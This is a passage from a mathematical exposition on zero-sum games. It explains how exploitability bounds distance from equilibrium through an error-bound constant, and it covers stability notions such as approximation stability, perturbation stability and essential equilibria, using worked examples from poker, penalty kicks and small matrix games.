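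There is also a direct proof, which has the advantage of showing where κ comes from. Exploitability is the largest of finitely many linear functions, v − (xᵀA)ⱼ, one for each column j. Divide the row player's mixed strategies into pieces, one for each column, so that piece j contains the strategies against which column j is a best reply. Each piece is a polytope, and on each piece exploitability is a single linear function. The pieces have finitely many corners in total. For every corner outside X*, divide the exploitability by the distance from X*, and let κ be the smallest of these ratios. The rest takes four steps:

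1. Any strategy x lies in some piece, so it is a weighted average of that piece's corners.
2. Since exploitability is linear on the piece, the exploitability of x is the same weighted average of the corners' exploitabilities.
3. Replace each corner by its nearest strategy in X* and take the same weighted average. The result is in X*, because X* is convex, and its distance from x is at most the weighted average of the corners' distances.
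4. Each corner's distance is at most its exploitability divided by κ. So the distance of x from X* is at most the exploitability of x divided by κ.

The column player has a constant of the same kind, and the smaller of the two constants works for both players. At the corner with the smallest ratio, the two sides of the inequality are equal, so no larger κ works.

In the game with unequal stakes, the row player's mixed strategies form a triangle whose corners are the three pure strategies. It splits into three smaller triangles that meet at the equilibrium. The corners outside X* are the pure strategies themselves:

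| Row player's strategy | Exploitability | Distance from equilibrium | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1/151 | 51/151 | 1/51 |
| Always 2 | 1/151 | 101/151 | 1/101 |
| Always 3 | 1/151 | 150/151 | 1/150 |

For the column player there are six corners to check, and the smallest ratio is again 1/150, for the strategy that chooses 1 two thirds of the time and 2 one third of the time. The column player should choose 3 once in 151 rounds, and omitting it costs less than a two-hundredth of a cent. So κ is 1/150 of a dollar. If the stakes are g, 2g and 1, with g at most 1/2, the same calculation gives κ = 2g/3. So κ can be as close to zero as we like, even though all the payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

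The proof doesn't require a unique equilibrium. In von Stengel's game with two rows and three columns, the column player's equilibrium strategies are all those that use columns 2 and 3 equally often, which form a segment. If the two probabilities differ by t, the exploitability is t. The distance is t/2, because moving that much probability from one column to the other makes them equal. The ratio of exploitability to distance is therefore 2 for every non-equilibrium strategy.

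The proof also works when strategies aren't lists of probabilities, as long as each player's strategies form a polytope and the payoff is linear in each player's strategy. This covers poker and other games with many moves, where one can describe a strategy by the probability that a player makes each sequence of moves. Chakrabarti, Farina and Kroer (2023) use the inequality for such games in *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles*. They add that the constant is generally hard to evaluate, partly because the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of actions. The linear bound can fail for curved strategy sets, which don't have finitely many corners.

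### Three names for one inequality

Several fields use this inequality under different names. Some papers call it sharpness, while Anagnostides and Sandholm call it an error bound with modulus κ. They measure Euclidean distance, treating the two players' strategies as one vector, which lowers κ from 1/150 to about 1/187 in the game with unequal stakes.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-Point Optimization*, use a related condition, saddle-point metric subregularity. Suppose the players switch from (x, y) to another pair (x′, y′). If each switch took place while the other player stayed put, the players' gains would add up to x′ᵀAy − xᵀAy′. The condition requires that, for every pair that isn't an equilibrium, some switch makes this sum large relative to the distance travelled:

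(x′ᵀAy − xᵀAy′) / (distance from (x, y) to (x′, y′)) ≥ C × (distance from (x, y) to the nearest equilibrium)

The most that the two gains can add up to is the duality gap, and no two pairs of mixed strategies are more than a Euclidean distance of 2 apart. An error bound with modulus κ therefore implies the condition with C = κ/2. (The general definition allows a power of the distance on the right, which makes it weaker near equilibrium.)

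Anagnostides and Sandholm trace the error bound to a 1995 paper by Paul Tseng on a broader class of problems that includes two-player constant-sum games. *First-Order Algorithm with O(ln(1/ε)) Convergence for ε-Equilibrium in Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm, 2012) uses such a constant to bound the number of steps its algorithm takes to find an ε-equilibrium. That number is proportional to ln(1/ε), so each extra digit of accuracy takes about the same number of steps, but a game with a smaller constant needs more steps per digit. Wei and colleagues then proved their condition for all games in which the strategy sets are polytopes, whether or not the equilibrium is unique. They later found that a lemma in a 2008 version of Gilpin and colleagues' work gives a simpler proof.

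That lemma shows that a constant exists but doesn't give its size. Mordukhovich, Peña and Roshchina (2010) found an exact formula for it in *Applying Metric Regularity to Compute a Condition Measure of a Smoothing Algorithm*. (Their condition measure is the reciprocal of κ, so it would be about 187 for the game above.) In effect, the formula takes each pair of strategies outside equilibrium and finds the fastest rate at which the duality gap can fall as the players move from that pair. The smallest of these rates is κ. The rate depends only on which actions are best replies and which have probability zero, so there are finitely many rates to compare. They don't offer the formula as a practical method, since working out a constant of this kind may be as hard as solving the game.

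### What makes κ small

For a 2×2 game without a pure equilibrium, κ is D times the smallest probability that either player gives to any action at equilibrium. Here D = b + c − a − d, where the payoffs are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. The row player's exploitability rises at the rate b − d on one side of p* and c − a on the other. Since q* = (b − d)/D, these rates are q*D and (1 − q*)D. The column player's rates are likewise p*D and (1 − p*)D, and κ is the smallest of these four rates. In the penalty game, κ is 59.66 × 0.385, or 23 percentage points.

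A player's losses depend on how often the opponent uses an action because the opponent's equilibrium mix makes all the actions that the player uses equally good. When the row player shifts probability among those actions, the payoff rises against some columns and falls against others, and the changes average to zero under the column player's equilibrium mix. If that mix contains a very rare column, a large gain against it can balance a small loss against all the others. The opponent can then exploit only the small loss. For example, if the row player always chooses 3, the payoff rises by 150/151 against column 3, which the column player chooses with probability 1/151 at equilibrium, and falls by only 1/151 against the other two columns.

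In larger games, two other things can make κ small. Anagnostides and Sandholm identify three quantities altogether:

- **The smallest equilibrium probability, α.** This is the least probability that either player gives to an action they use at equilibrium.
- **The slack of unused actions, β.** An action that a player doesn't use earns less than the actions they do use, and β is the smallest such shortfall. If neither player has an unused action, β is 1 by convention.
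- **The distance from singularity, γ.** Keep only the rows and columns that the players use, and pick one of each as a reference. For every other row and column, work out how much the row's advantage over the reference row changes when the opponent moves from the reference column to the other column. These numbers form a smaller matrix, and γ measures how far its columns are from being linearly dependent. (The same holds for its rows.) In a 2×2 game the smaller matrix is a single number, D or −D, so γ is D.

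Slack can matter even when the other two quantities are large. If we add a third row to matching pennies in which the row player loses 0.01 whatever the column player does, both players still mix evenly between heads and tails at equilibrium, so α is still 1/2 and γ is still 4. But a row player who always plays the new row is at distance 1 from equilibrium and loses only 0.01 a round, so κ falls from 2 to at most 0.01.

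If γ is close to zero, a player can shift probability among the used actions in a way that hardly changes the payoff, whatever the opponent does. If γ is exactly zero, the payoff doesn't change at all, and the player has more than one equilibrium strategy.

The theorem that combines these quantities applies to nondegenerate games, which have a unique equilibrium and no coincidental ties between used and unused actions. Let k be the number of actions of the player who has fewer, and M the largest payoff in absolute value. Up to a constant factor and smaller terms,

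κ ≥ α²βγ / (k³M)

The proof treats two kinds of mistake separately. In the first, the row player puts a substantial probability w on unused rows. If the column player keeps playing the equilibrium mix, every unused row earns at least β less than the value, so the row player loses at least wβ. Otherwise the row player is using the right rows in the wrong proportions, and γ guarantees that the payoff against some column changes noticeably. If that change is a loss, the column player can exploit it directly. If it is a gain of size s, losses against other columns must balance it. Since the column player uses every relevant column with probability at least α, some loss must be at least about αs.

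The bound can be very loose. In the game with unequal stakes, α is 1/151, β is 1 and γ is about 0.03, so the expression α²βγ/(k³M) is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The true κ, in the Euclidean distance that the theorem uses, is about 0.005. The theorem is more useful for showing which features of a game matter than for calculating κ. It also doesn't cover games such as Kuhn's poker, where the first player has a range of equilibrium strategies. The argument with corners shows that κ is positive in Kuhn's game too, but Anagnostides and Sandholm leave open how to describe κ in such games by similar quantities.

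### Random noise in the payoffs

A game with payoffs between 0 and 1 and only three actions per player can have an arbitrarily small κ. Writing down a stake of g = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes only about a hundred binary digits, so κ can be exponentially small in the length of the game's description. Lazarsfeld and colleagues found this kind of gap between payoff and distance for optimistic multiplicative weights.

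How often should we expect such games in practice? Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng invented smoothed analysis in the early 2000s to answer a similar question about linear programming. The simplex algorithm is very slow on some specially constructed problems but fast on nearly all real ones. They let an adversary choose the problem, added a little random noise to it, and showed that the noise almost always destroys the features that make the algorithm slow.

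Anagnostides and Sandholm do the same for games. An adversary picks a matrix with payoffs between −1 and 1, and each entry then receives an independent normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. They prove that, with high probability, κ is at least a polynomial in σ and 1/(nm), where n and m are the numbers of rows and columns. Any pair of strategies with a duality gap of ε in the noisy game is then at a distance of at most ε times a polynomial in n, m and 1/σ from the equilibrium. In the game with unequal stakes, if g is a millionth and σ is 0.01, the noise is much larger than the stakes on 1 and 2, so the choice between these numbers typically matters by about a cent instead of a ten-thousandth of a cent.

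To prove the theorem, Anagnostides and Sandholm show that α, β and γ are each unlikely to be close to zero. This is hard because all three depend on which actions the players use at equilibrium, which depends on the noise. There are exponentially many combinations of used actions, too many to add up the probability of failure for each. Anagnostides and Sandholm instead suppose that a particular combination is the right one, and describe the random matrix by new variables that include the equilibrium probabilities. The probability density of each relevant quantity then changes only slowly near zero, so the quantity is unlikely to be very close to zero.

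The result concerns how κ scales with the size of the game, and its constants are weak for small games. For a 3×3 game with a largest payoff of about 1 and noise of σ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence only that the row player's smallest equilibrium probability is above roughly 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A more serious limitation is that the noise is independent in every entry. Errors in a model of poker would not be independent, and Kuhn's game is an example of how a property of almost all matrices can fail when the rules tie payoffs together. Anagnostides and Sandholm leave noise that is dependent across entries for later work, and suspect that similar results hold for games with many moves.

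### Hard to exploit, or close to an equilibrium

Solving a game approximately can mean finding an ε-equilibrium, where no player can gain more than ε by deviating, or finding strategies whose probabilities are within ε of those in an actual equilibrium. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, call the corresponding notions for fixed points weak and strong approximation. They compare a weak approximation to a physical system that is slightly off balance but far from its point of rest.

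In constant-sum games, the two inequalities above relate the gap to the distance from equilibrium. A pair of strategies at summed distance δ from equilibrium has a gap of at most Rδ. Guaranteeing a summed distance of at most δ requires a gap of at most κδ. In the game with unequal stakes, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 requires a gap below 1/15,000 of a dollar. If g is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it requires a gap below about 2⁻¹⁰⁷.

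That is an extremely small number, but it can be written with 108 binary digits, hardly more than the payoffs need. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that for every two-player game, even one in which the players' interests aren't opposed, and every target distance, there is an ε such that every ε-equilibrium is within the target distance of an equilibrium. The number of digits in this ε is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

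With three players the conversion fails. Etessami and Yannakakis construct games with a single equilibrium in which an ε-equilibrium can be almost as far from it as possible, even though ε is so small that writing it out would take exponentially many digits. They also show that finding strategies near an equilibrium of a three-player game is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given whole number. When they wrote, nobody knew whether that problem was in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

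Two-player constant-sum games don't have this difficulty, because linear programming finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time. Some stricter kinds of equilibrium can also be found exactly in polynomial time. One is a proper equilibrium, which still makes sense if players occasionally make mistakes and make worse mistakes much less often. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds one exactly, with rational probabilities, in games with many moves. Solving the game with a very small fixed chance of mistakes would only approximate such an equilibrium.

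Which notion matters depends on how the equilibrium is used. Someone who wants to avoid losing money needs only low exploitability, and the row player in the game above gives up less than a cent per round by always choosing 3. Someone who wants to predict what people will do needs to know the probabilities. The theory predicts that the row player chooses 3 with probability 1/151, but a row player who plays very differently has almost no incentive to change.

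### What it means that limit hold'em is solved

Linear programming becomes impractical when a game is too large for a computer's memory, and the two notions then differ in practice too. In 2015, Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin announced in *Science* that they had solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The game has more than 10¹⁴ decision points. Their program improved its strategy by playing against itself, and when it stopped, they computed the exact best reply to the resulting strategy.

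An opponent who played the perfect reply would win just under a thousandth of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Bowling's team chose a thousandth as the target because so small a gain means little to a person. Someone who played the perfect reply for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of not being ahead at the end.

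This figure is a certificate that anyone with enough computing power can check by recomputing the best reply, regardless of how the program found the strategy or whether its method has a theoretical guarantee. The certificate also bounds the value of the game. The dealer's strategy guarantees the dealer at least 87.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average, and the other player's strategy holds the dealer to at most 89.7. The value, which is the dealer's advantage, lies between these two amounts, and the width of the interval is the duality gap.

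But the certificate doesn't show how close the strategy is to an equilibrium strategy. Bounding that distance would require κ, and nobody has published a useful estimate of κ for a game of this size. Even a κ of one ten-thousandth of a big blind, which would be large compared with the stakes in some rare situations, would make the bound greater than 1 and therefore uninformative. The computed strategy almost never just calls as the dealer's first action, but its low exploitability alone doesn't imply that every equilibrium strategy avoids calling there. In Kuhn's game, for example, the passive and aggressive styles are equally unexploitable.

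Later programs played games for which even the exploitability certificate is too hard to compute. DeepStack and Libratus beat professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em in matches that ended in late 2016 and early 2017. Because players can bet any amount, that game has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to compute an exact best reply. Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, is also too large. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the level of human experts in that game in 2022. For games like these, Timbers and colleagues train a second program to beat the first. A better opponent might win more, so the second program's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability.

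## Games with slightly wrong payoffs: what keeps near-equilibrium play near equilibrium

Palacios-Huerta estimated the payoffs of the penalty game from real kicks, so they are almost certainly slightly wrong, as are the payoffs of most games that describe real situations. The equilibria of such a game are a useful prediction only if they are close to the equilibria of the game people actually play.

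In matching pennies with a stake of h, the winner gains h and the loser loses h. For every h above 0, the only equilibrium is for both players to mix evenly. The duality gap is 2h times the summed distance from equilibrium, so κ, the modulus of the error bound, is 2h. The value is 0 for every stake, but at h = 0 the equilibrium set jumps from a single pair of strategies to all pairs, because nobody can win anything.

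### What changes gradually and what jumps

If every entry of the payoff matrix A changes by at most ε, the game's value v also changes by at most ε. An expected payoff is a weighted average of entries, so it changes by at most ε. A row player's strategy that guaranteed v therefore now guarantees at least v − ε, and a column player's strategy that held the row player to v now holds them to at most v + ε.

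The value often moves much less than this. In the penalty game, suppose the true scoring rate when both players choose the non-natural side is 61.3% rather than 58.3%, a difference of about one standard error. The value rises only from 79.6% to 80.1%, because this combination comes up in about 16% of penalties.

A tiny error in the payoffs can destroy equilibria, but a small enough error can't create one far from all the existing ones. For example, a stake of a millionth destroys every equilibrium of the game with h = 0 except those near the even mix. New equilibria must stay close to the old ones because, if the payoffs of a sequence of games converge to those of A, their values converge to v. An equilibrium strategy of the row player in each game earns at least that game's value against every column, so any limit point of these strategies earns at least v against every column of A, and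 therefore belongs to X*.

In von Stengel's game from the second section, the row player's payoffs in the two rows are 1 and 1 in column 1, 2 and 0 in column 2, and 0 and 2 in column 3. The table shows what happens if the payoff in column 1 changes slightly.

| Payoff in column 1 | Value | Row player's equilibrium strategies | Column player's equilibrium strategies | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Row 1 with any probability from 0.495 to 0.505 | Column 1 only | 0.01 |
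| 1 | 1 | The even mix | Column 1, an even mix of columns 2 and 3, or any mixture of these | 2 |
| 1.01 | 1 | The even mix | An even mix of columns 2 and 3 | 0.01 |

An error of 0.01 in either direction reduces the column player's set of equilibrium strategies to one of its endpoints. It also cuts κ from 2 to 0.01, because the column player now has a strategy at distance 1 from equilibrium that loses only 0.01. So an arbitrarily small change to the payoffs can reduce κ from 2 to nearly 0.

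The row player's set, however, can widen from a point to a short segment. Viossat (2009), in *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?*, proves that this can happen when only one player has a unique equilibrium strategy. If both do, the equilibrium stays unique after small changes, the players keep using the same actions, and κ changes gradually. Exploitability is convex, so its ratio to distance is smallest right next to the equilibrium, where it depends only on payoffs against the actions the opponent uses.

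### Two definitions of a stable game

Two papers define classes of games in which near-equilibrium play must be close to an exact equilibrium. In *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games*, Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2010) asked when an approximate equilibrium helps predict what people will do. In *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games*, Balcan and Braverman (2017) were concerned with errors in the payoffs. Both papers consider all two-player games, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To compare two pairs of strategies, they measure how far apart each player's two strategies are and take the larger distance.

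| Condition | Which pairs of strategies | Must lie within Δ of |
|---|---|---|
| (ε, Δ)-approximation stability | Every ε-equilibrium | One particular equilibrium |
| (ε, Δ)-perturbation stability | Every equilibrium of every game whose payoffs differ by at most ε | Some equilibrium of the original game |

In the definition of perturbation stability, the errors in the two players' payoffs are independent of each other, so a slightly misstated constant-sum game may not be constant-sum.

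Approximation stability is the stricter condition. It requires all the strategy pairs it covers to be near the same equilibrium, so it rules out games with equilibria that are far apart. It also covers more pairs, because an ε-equilibrium can include a bad action as long as the player rarely uses it, whereas an equilibrium of a slightly wrong game uses only actions that are nearly the best. In an example from Balcan and Braverman, each player has one action that pays 1 and another that pays 0.9, whatever the opponent does. Errors below 0.05 do not change the equilibrium. But a player who chooses the worse action half the time loses only 0.05, so some 0.05-equilibria are at distance 0.5 from it.

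Balcan and Braverman prove that a game is (ε, Δ)-perturbation-stable exactly when every pair of strategies that uses only actions paying within 2ε of a best reply is within Δ of some equilibrium. The factor of 2 arises because an error can lower one action's payoff by ε and raise another's by ε. Conversely, errors of at most ε are enough to make every action used in such a pair a best reply, so the pair is an exact equilibrium of the changed game.

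### How stability differs from strictness

In a strict equilibrium, each player's strategy is the only best reply to the other's. Such an equilibrium is always in pure strategies, because every action in an equilibrium mix is itself a best reply. Matching pennies therefore has no strict equilibrium, but it is very stable. With payoffs of 0 and 1, Awasthi and colleagues calculate that if either player is at distance Δ from the even mix, one of the players can gain at least Δ(1 + 2Δ)/(1 + 4Δ) by switching, which is 0.086 when Δ is 0.1. Strictness requires that a player who deviates loses by it, whereas approximation stability requires only that someone, often the opponent, could then gain by switching.

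Games with strict equilibria can also fail to be approximation-stable. The two friends who want to meet have two strict equilibria, at the station and at the harbour. No single equilibrium is close to both, so the game isn't approximation-stable for any small Δ. Balcan and Braverman describe a similar game that is perturbation-stable. Two people can each stay at home for a payoff of 1/2 or go out to one of several places, where they get 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. The game has many equilibria, but changing the payoffs by ε moves each of them by at most 4ε, for any ε below 1/12.

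Another of their examples is a zero-sum game with a single, strict equilibrium that is unstable under both definitions:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 − δ |
| Row 2 | 1 − δ | 1 − 2δ |

Row 1 is always better than row 2 by δ, and column 2 is always better than column 1 by δ, so the players choose row 1 and column 2. If we swap the entries 1 and 1 − 2δ, an error of 2δ in each, the only equilibrium becomes row 2 and column 1, so both players' equilibrium strategies move the maximum distance. The original equilibrium is strict however small δ is, since strictness requires only that a player lose something by switching.

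### What stability is worth in general two-player games

When the players' interests aren't opposed, linear programming no longer finds an equilibrium. Finding one is PPAD-hard, which means that a fast method would also solve a large class of related problems quickly. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every game with n actions per player has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses at most about (log n)/ε² actions. An algorithm can therefore try all small sets of actions. Stability reduces the number of sets to try:

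| Type of game | Time to find an approximate equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Any two-player game | n to the power O((log n)/ε²) |
| (ε, Δ)-approximation-stable | n to the power O((Δ/ε)² log(1 + 1/Δ) log n) |
| (ε/2, Δ)-perturbation-stable, with at most n to the power O((Δ/ε)²) equilibria | The same |
| (ε, Δ)-approximation-stable with Δ ≤ 2ε − 6ε² | n to the power O(1/ε), for an error of order ε |

For Δ = 0.1, the exponent in the second row is about a fortieth of the one in the first, ignoring constants. The algorithm's output is also within Δ of an exact equilibrium, even if its input payoffs are wrong by up to ε/6.

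The speed-up is possible because equilibrium strategies in a stable game put most of their probability on a few actions. Suppose one instead spread its probability thinly over many actions. We could divide those actions randomly into two halves and move some probability from one half to the other. With many actions, the two halves do about equally well against every reply, so the opponent would have almost nothing to gain from the move. The player making the move would lose nothing, because all those actions were equally good. The result would be an ε-equilibrium far from the original, which contradicts stability.

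Stability helps most if it holds for all small errors. Balcan and Braverman call a game t-uniformly stable if errors of any sufficiently small size ε move the equilibria by at most tε. If t grows no faster than a power of log n, and the game doesn't have too many equilibria, they can find an equilibrium with error 1/poly(n) in n^poly(log n) time, which is slightly more than polynomial. The same task is PPAD-hard in general games.

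Weak forms of stability do not help with finding approximate equilibria. Balcan and Braverman show that finding an ε-equilibrium in an approximation-stable game with Δ = 8ε^(1/4) is as hard as finding an (8ε)^(1/4)-equilibrium in an arbitrary game. They embed the arbitrary game in a larger game similar to matching pennies, in which the players choose the embedded game's actions only with small total probability. This keeps all the approximate equilibria of the larger game close together, but finding an accurate one still requires approximately solving the embedded game.

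### The guarantee in constant-sum games

Constant-sum games don't need any of these algorithms, because linear programming solves them exactly. They also satisfy a form of both stability conditions automatically.

The duality gap of an ε-equilibrium is at most 2ε, so by the error bound the sum of the players' distances from X* and Y* is at most 2ε/κ.

Suppose the players are at an equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are wrong by at most ε. Neither player can gain by switching strategies in the wrong game, but in the true game a player might gain up to 2ε, since the errors may make the current strategy look better by ε and the alternative look worse by ε. The duality gap in the true game is therefore at most 4ε, and the summed distance is at most 4ε/κ. If both players use the same wrong matrix, the wrong game is also constant-sum, with some value v′. In the true game, the best reply to the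 column player's strategy then earns at most v′ + ε, and the row player's strategy guarantees at least v′ − ε, so the gap is at most 2ε and the summed distance is at most 2ε/κ.

In the penalty game, κ is 22.99 percentage points. For ε = 1 percentage point, the table shows both bounds and the largest distance that can actually occur.

| Situation | Bound on summed distance | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|
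| Neither player can gain more than 1 point by switching | 2/22.99 = 0.087 | 0.084 |
| Both players rely on the same table of scoring rates, with errors of up to 1 point | 2/22.99 = 0.087 | 0.041 |
| Each player relies on a different table, with errors of up to 1 point | 4/22.99 = 0.174 | 0.067 |

The largest distance in the top row occurs when the kicker shoots to the non-natural side 35.0% of the time instead of 38.5%, and the goalkeeper dives there 46.8% of the time instead of 42.0%. The kicker could then gain a point by always shooting to the natural side, and the goalkeeper could gain a point by always diving to that side. The bound 4ε/κ is loose in this game but exact in Balcan and Braverman's game with the strict equilibrium. In that game κ = δ, and errors of δ/2 can make each player indifferent between their two actions. Both players could then always choose the wrong action, and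 their distances from equilibrium would sum to 2.

Awasthi and colleagues show by cases that rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of 0, 1/2 and 1, is approximation-stable with Δ = 4ε for ε up to 1/6. The error bound gives the same Δ directly, since κ is 1/2 in that game.

When κ is small, the guarantee can be useless. In the game with stakes of 1 cent, 2 cents and 1 dollar, κ is two thirds of a cent, so an error of one cent gives a bound above the maximum possible distance. The equilibria can move almost that far. If someone writes the 1-cent payoff as 0, the column player can avoid paying by always choosing 1, so every strategy of the row player is an equilibrium strategy, including always choosing 3.

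An analyst knows κ only for the game they wrote down, and the κ of the true game may be very different. But the payoffs of the two games differ by at most ε, so every true equilibrium lies within 4ε/κ of an equilibrium of the written game, using the written game's κ. Some equilibria of the written game may still be far from every true one. Suppose we write von Stengel's game with a payoff of 1 in column 1, and the true payoff is 1.01. The true equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the written game, but so is always choosing column 1, which is as far from the true equilibrium as possible.

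### Why a single centre is harder

An ε-equilibrium lies within 2ε/κ of its nearest equilibrium, but approximation stability requires a single equilibrium that is close to every ε-equilibrium. Exact equilibria are also ε-equilibria, so this also requires X* and Y* to have small diameter. If every equilibrium lies within ρ of a particular one, then every ε-equilibrium lies within ρ + 2ε/κ of that one.

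In Kuhn's poker, the first player has two equilibrium mixes that share no plan and are at distance 1 from each other. Every strategy is at least 1/2 away from at least one of them, so the game fails the condition for every Δ below 1/2, however small ε is. In von Stengel's game, the two ends of the column player's set are also at distance 1. Their midpoint is the best centre and gives ρ = 1/2. With κ = 2, the condition then holds with Δ = 1/2 + ε.

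Making the equilibrium unique doesn't by itself keep near-equilibrium play close to it. When the payoff in column 1 is 1.01, ρ is 0 but κ is only 0.01. The column player can choose any strategy in the old set and lose at most 0.01, so the 0.01-equilibria are still spread over a distance of 1.

Balcan and Braverman give an algorithm that estimates Δ for a constant-sum game. The hard step is finding the nearly unexploitable strategy farthest from a given one. Distance is a sum of absolute values, so the algorithm would have to try every combination of increases and decreases in the probabilities of the n actions, and there are 2ⁿ of these. Instead, they measure distance from an approximate equilibrium that uses only about (log n)/α² actions, where α is the chosen bound on the gain from deviating. Every other action starts at probability zero and can only go up, which leaves about n^(1/α²) combinations,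 each a linear program. For the resulting Δ, all (α/2)-equilibria lie within 2Δ of a single equilibrium, but no equilibrium has all α-equilibria within Δ/2.

### Errors that change which actions the players use

Anagnostides and Sandholm use a third kind of stability. They call a zero-sum game δ-support-stable if every change of size at most δ keeps the game nondegenerate and each player's equilibrium actions the same. They measure the size of a change by its spectral norm, which is the most that the matrix of changes can stretch a vector of length 1.

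The paper's example is the 2×2 identity matrix, in which the row player wins 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise, and the value is 1/2. After a small change in the payoffs, the value is still near 1/2. If either player always chose one action, the opponent could bring the row player's payoff close to 0 or 1, so both players must still mix. The paper states this only for δ below some constant, but the threshold is easy to calculate. Both players mix as long as each diagonal payoff is larger than each off-diagonal one. The smallest change that makes a diagonal payoff equal to an off-diagonal one moves both by 1/2, in opposite directions, and has size 1/√2, or about 0.71.

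The same calculation works for every 2×2 game without a pure equilibrium. The players stop mixing when an error reduces the smallest of the four differences between neighbouring payoffs, which is κ, to zero. In the penalty game, κ is 92.91 − 69.92 = 22.99 points. Errors of less than 11.5 points in each scoring rate can't reduce it to zero, so the estimated rates would have to be very wrong before a player should always choose the same side. In Anagnostides and Sandholm's units, with Euclidean distance for κ, the threshold and κ are both 16.3 points.

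In larger games the two quantities needn't be equal. Anagnostides and Sandholm prove that in an n × m game κ is at least a polynomial in δ, 1/n and 1/m. They prove this by showing that support stability keeps α, β and γ, the three quantities in their bound on κ, away from zero. Several standard algorithms therefore find accurate equilibria quickly in support-stable games.

A large κ doesn't imply support stability, though. Von Stengel's game has κ = 2 but isn't support-stable for any δ, because it has many equilibria and the definition requires a unique one. Anagnostides and Sandholm leave open whether their result holds for other, perhaps more natural, definitions of stability.

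### Essential equilibria

A similar idea dates from 1962, when Wen-Tsün Wu and Jia-He Jiang called an equilibrium essential if every small enough change in the payoffs leaves some equilibrium close to it. Later papers extend the idea to other settings, such as games with a very large number of players in *Essential Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games* (2020). Perturbation stability instead requires every equilibrium of the changed game to be near an equilibrium of the original game.

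In a two-player constant-sum game, an equilibrium is essential exactly when it is the only one. If it is the only one, the equilibria of nearby games must be close to it, because any limit of equilibria of games converging to the original is an equilibrium of the original. If there are others, at least one player has another equilibrium strategy. Suppose the row player does, and let x* be the row player's strategy in the given equilibrium, x̂ the other strategy, and c = x̂ − x*. For a small η > 0, give the row player a bonus of ηcᵢ for each action i, paid by the column player. This adds ηc·x to the row player's payoff from a strategy x, and the game remains constant-sum.

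1. In the new game, x̂ guarantees at least v + ηc·x̂, so the new value is at least this large.
2. Let x′ be any equilibrium strategy of the row player in the new game. Against an old equilibrium strategy of the column player, x′ earns at most v + ηc·x′.
3. So c·x′ is at least c·x̂, which is larger than c·x* by the squared Euclidean distance between x̂ and x*.

However small η is, c·x′ exceeds c·x* by at least a fixed amount, so x′ stays at least a fixed distance from x*. Some arbitrarily small changes to the payoffs therefore leave no equilibrium near x*.

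Kuhn's poker shows the same effect under a realistic change, a slightly different bet size. The first player has a range of equilibrium strategies, from passive to aggressive, only if the bet exactly equals the ante of 1 chip. If the bet is 0.99 chips, the only equilibrium strategy is very close to the aggressive end of that range, and if it is 1.01 chips, the only one is very close to the passive end. No strategy in the range is close to an equilibrium strategy in both games.

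### Stable sets of equilibria

The set of all equilibria is robust to small errors even when no single equilibrium is. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, therefore looked for stable sets instead of stable points. In the general form of their definitions, given by Hillas (1990) in *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, a stable set is a closed set of equilibria that is robust in some specified sense and contains no smaller such set. In their best-known version, the errors are in the strategies. Each player must choose every action with at least some tiny probability, and whatever those probabilities are, the new game must have an equilibrium near the stable set.

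Small slips in play and small errors in payoffs can rule out different equilibria. In von Stengel's game, small slips don't rule out any. If the row player mixes evenly and the column player uses columns 2 and 3 equally often, both players are indifferent between all their actions, and any equilibrium can be adjusted slightly to include the required slips. Each equilibrium is therefore a stable set on its own, although a small error in column 1's payoff would eliminate nearly all of them.

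In Kuhn's poker, slips matter because the first player's styles earn different amounts from different slips. If the second player's most common slip is to call a bet with the jack, the aggressive style earns more, and only strategies near it remain in equilibrium. If the most common slip is to bet the queen after a pass, only strategies near the passive style remain. A stable set must therefore include both styles, but it need not include any in between.

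According to *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025), Jean-François Mertens later replaced the definition's requirement that the set be as small as possible with one about connectedness. In Kuhn's game, any connected set of first-player equilibrium strategies that includes both ends of the segment contains all of it.

Games in which interests aren't opposed can have several separate groups of equilibria, and some may disappear after a small change in the payoffs. To distinguish these from the others, game theorists assign each connected group a whole number called its index, and *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* calls a group essential if its index isn't zero. The indices of the groups in a game add up to 1. In a two-player constant-sum game, the equilibria are the pairs in X* × Y*, a convex set and therefore a single connected group. Its index must be 1, so it is always essential.

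## Rock-paper-scissors played repeatedly: whether play returns to equilibrium

The error bound shows that when play is far from equilibrium, some player can gain by changing strategy, but not that the change brings play any closer to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors the incentive to change is strong, but many natural ways of following it make play cycle.

With stakes of 1, the payoff matrix is:

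| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

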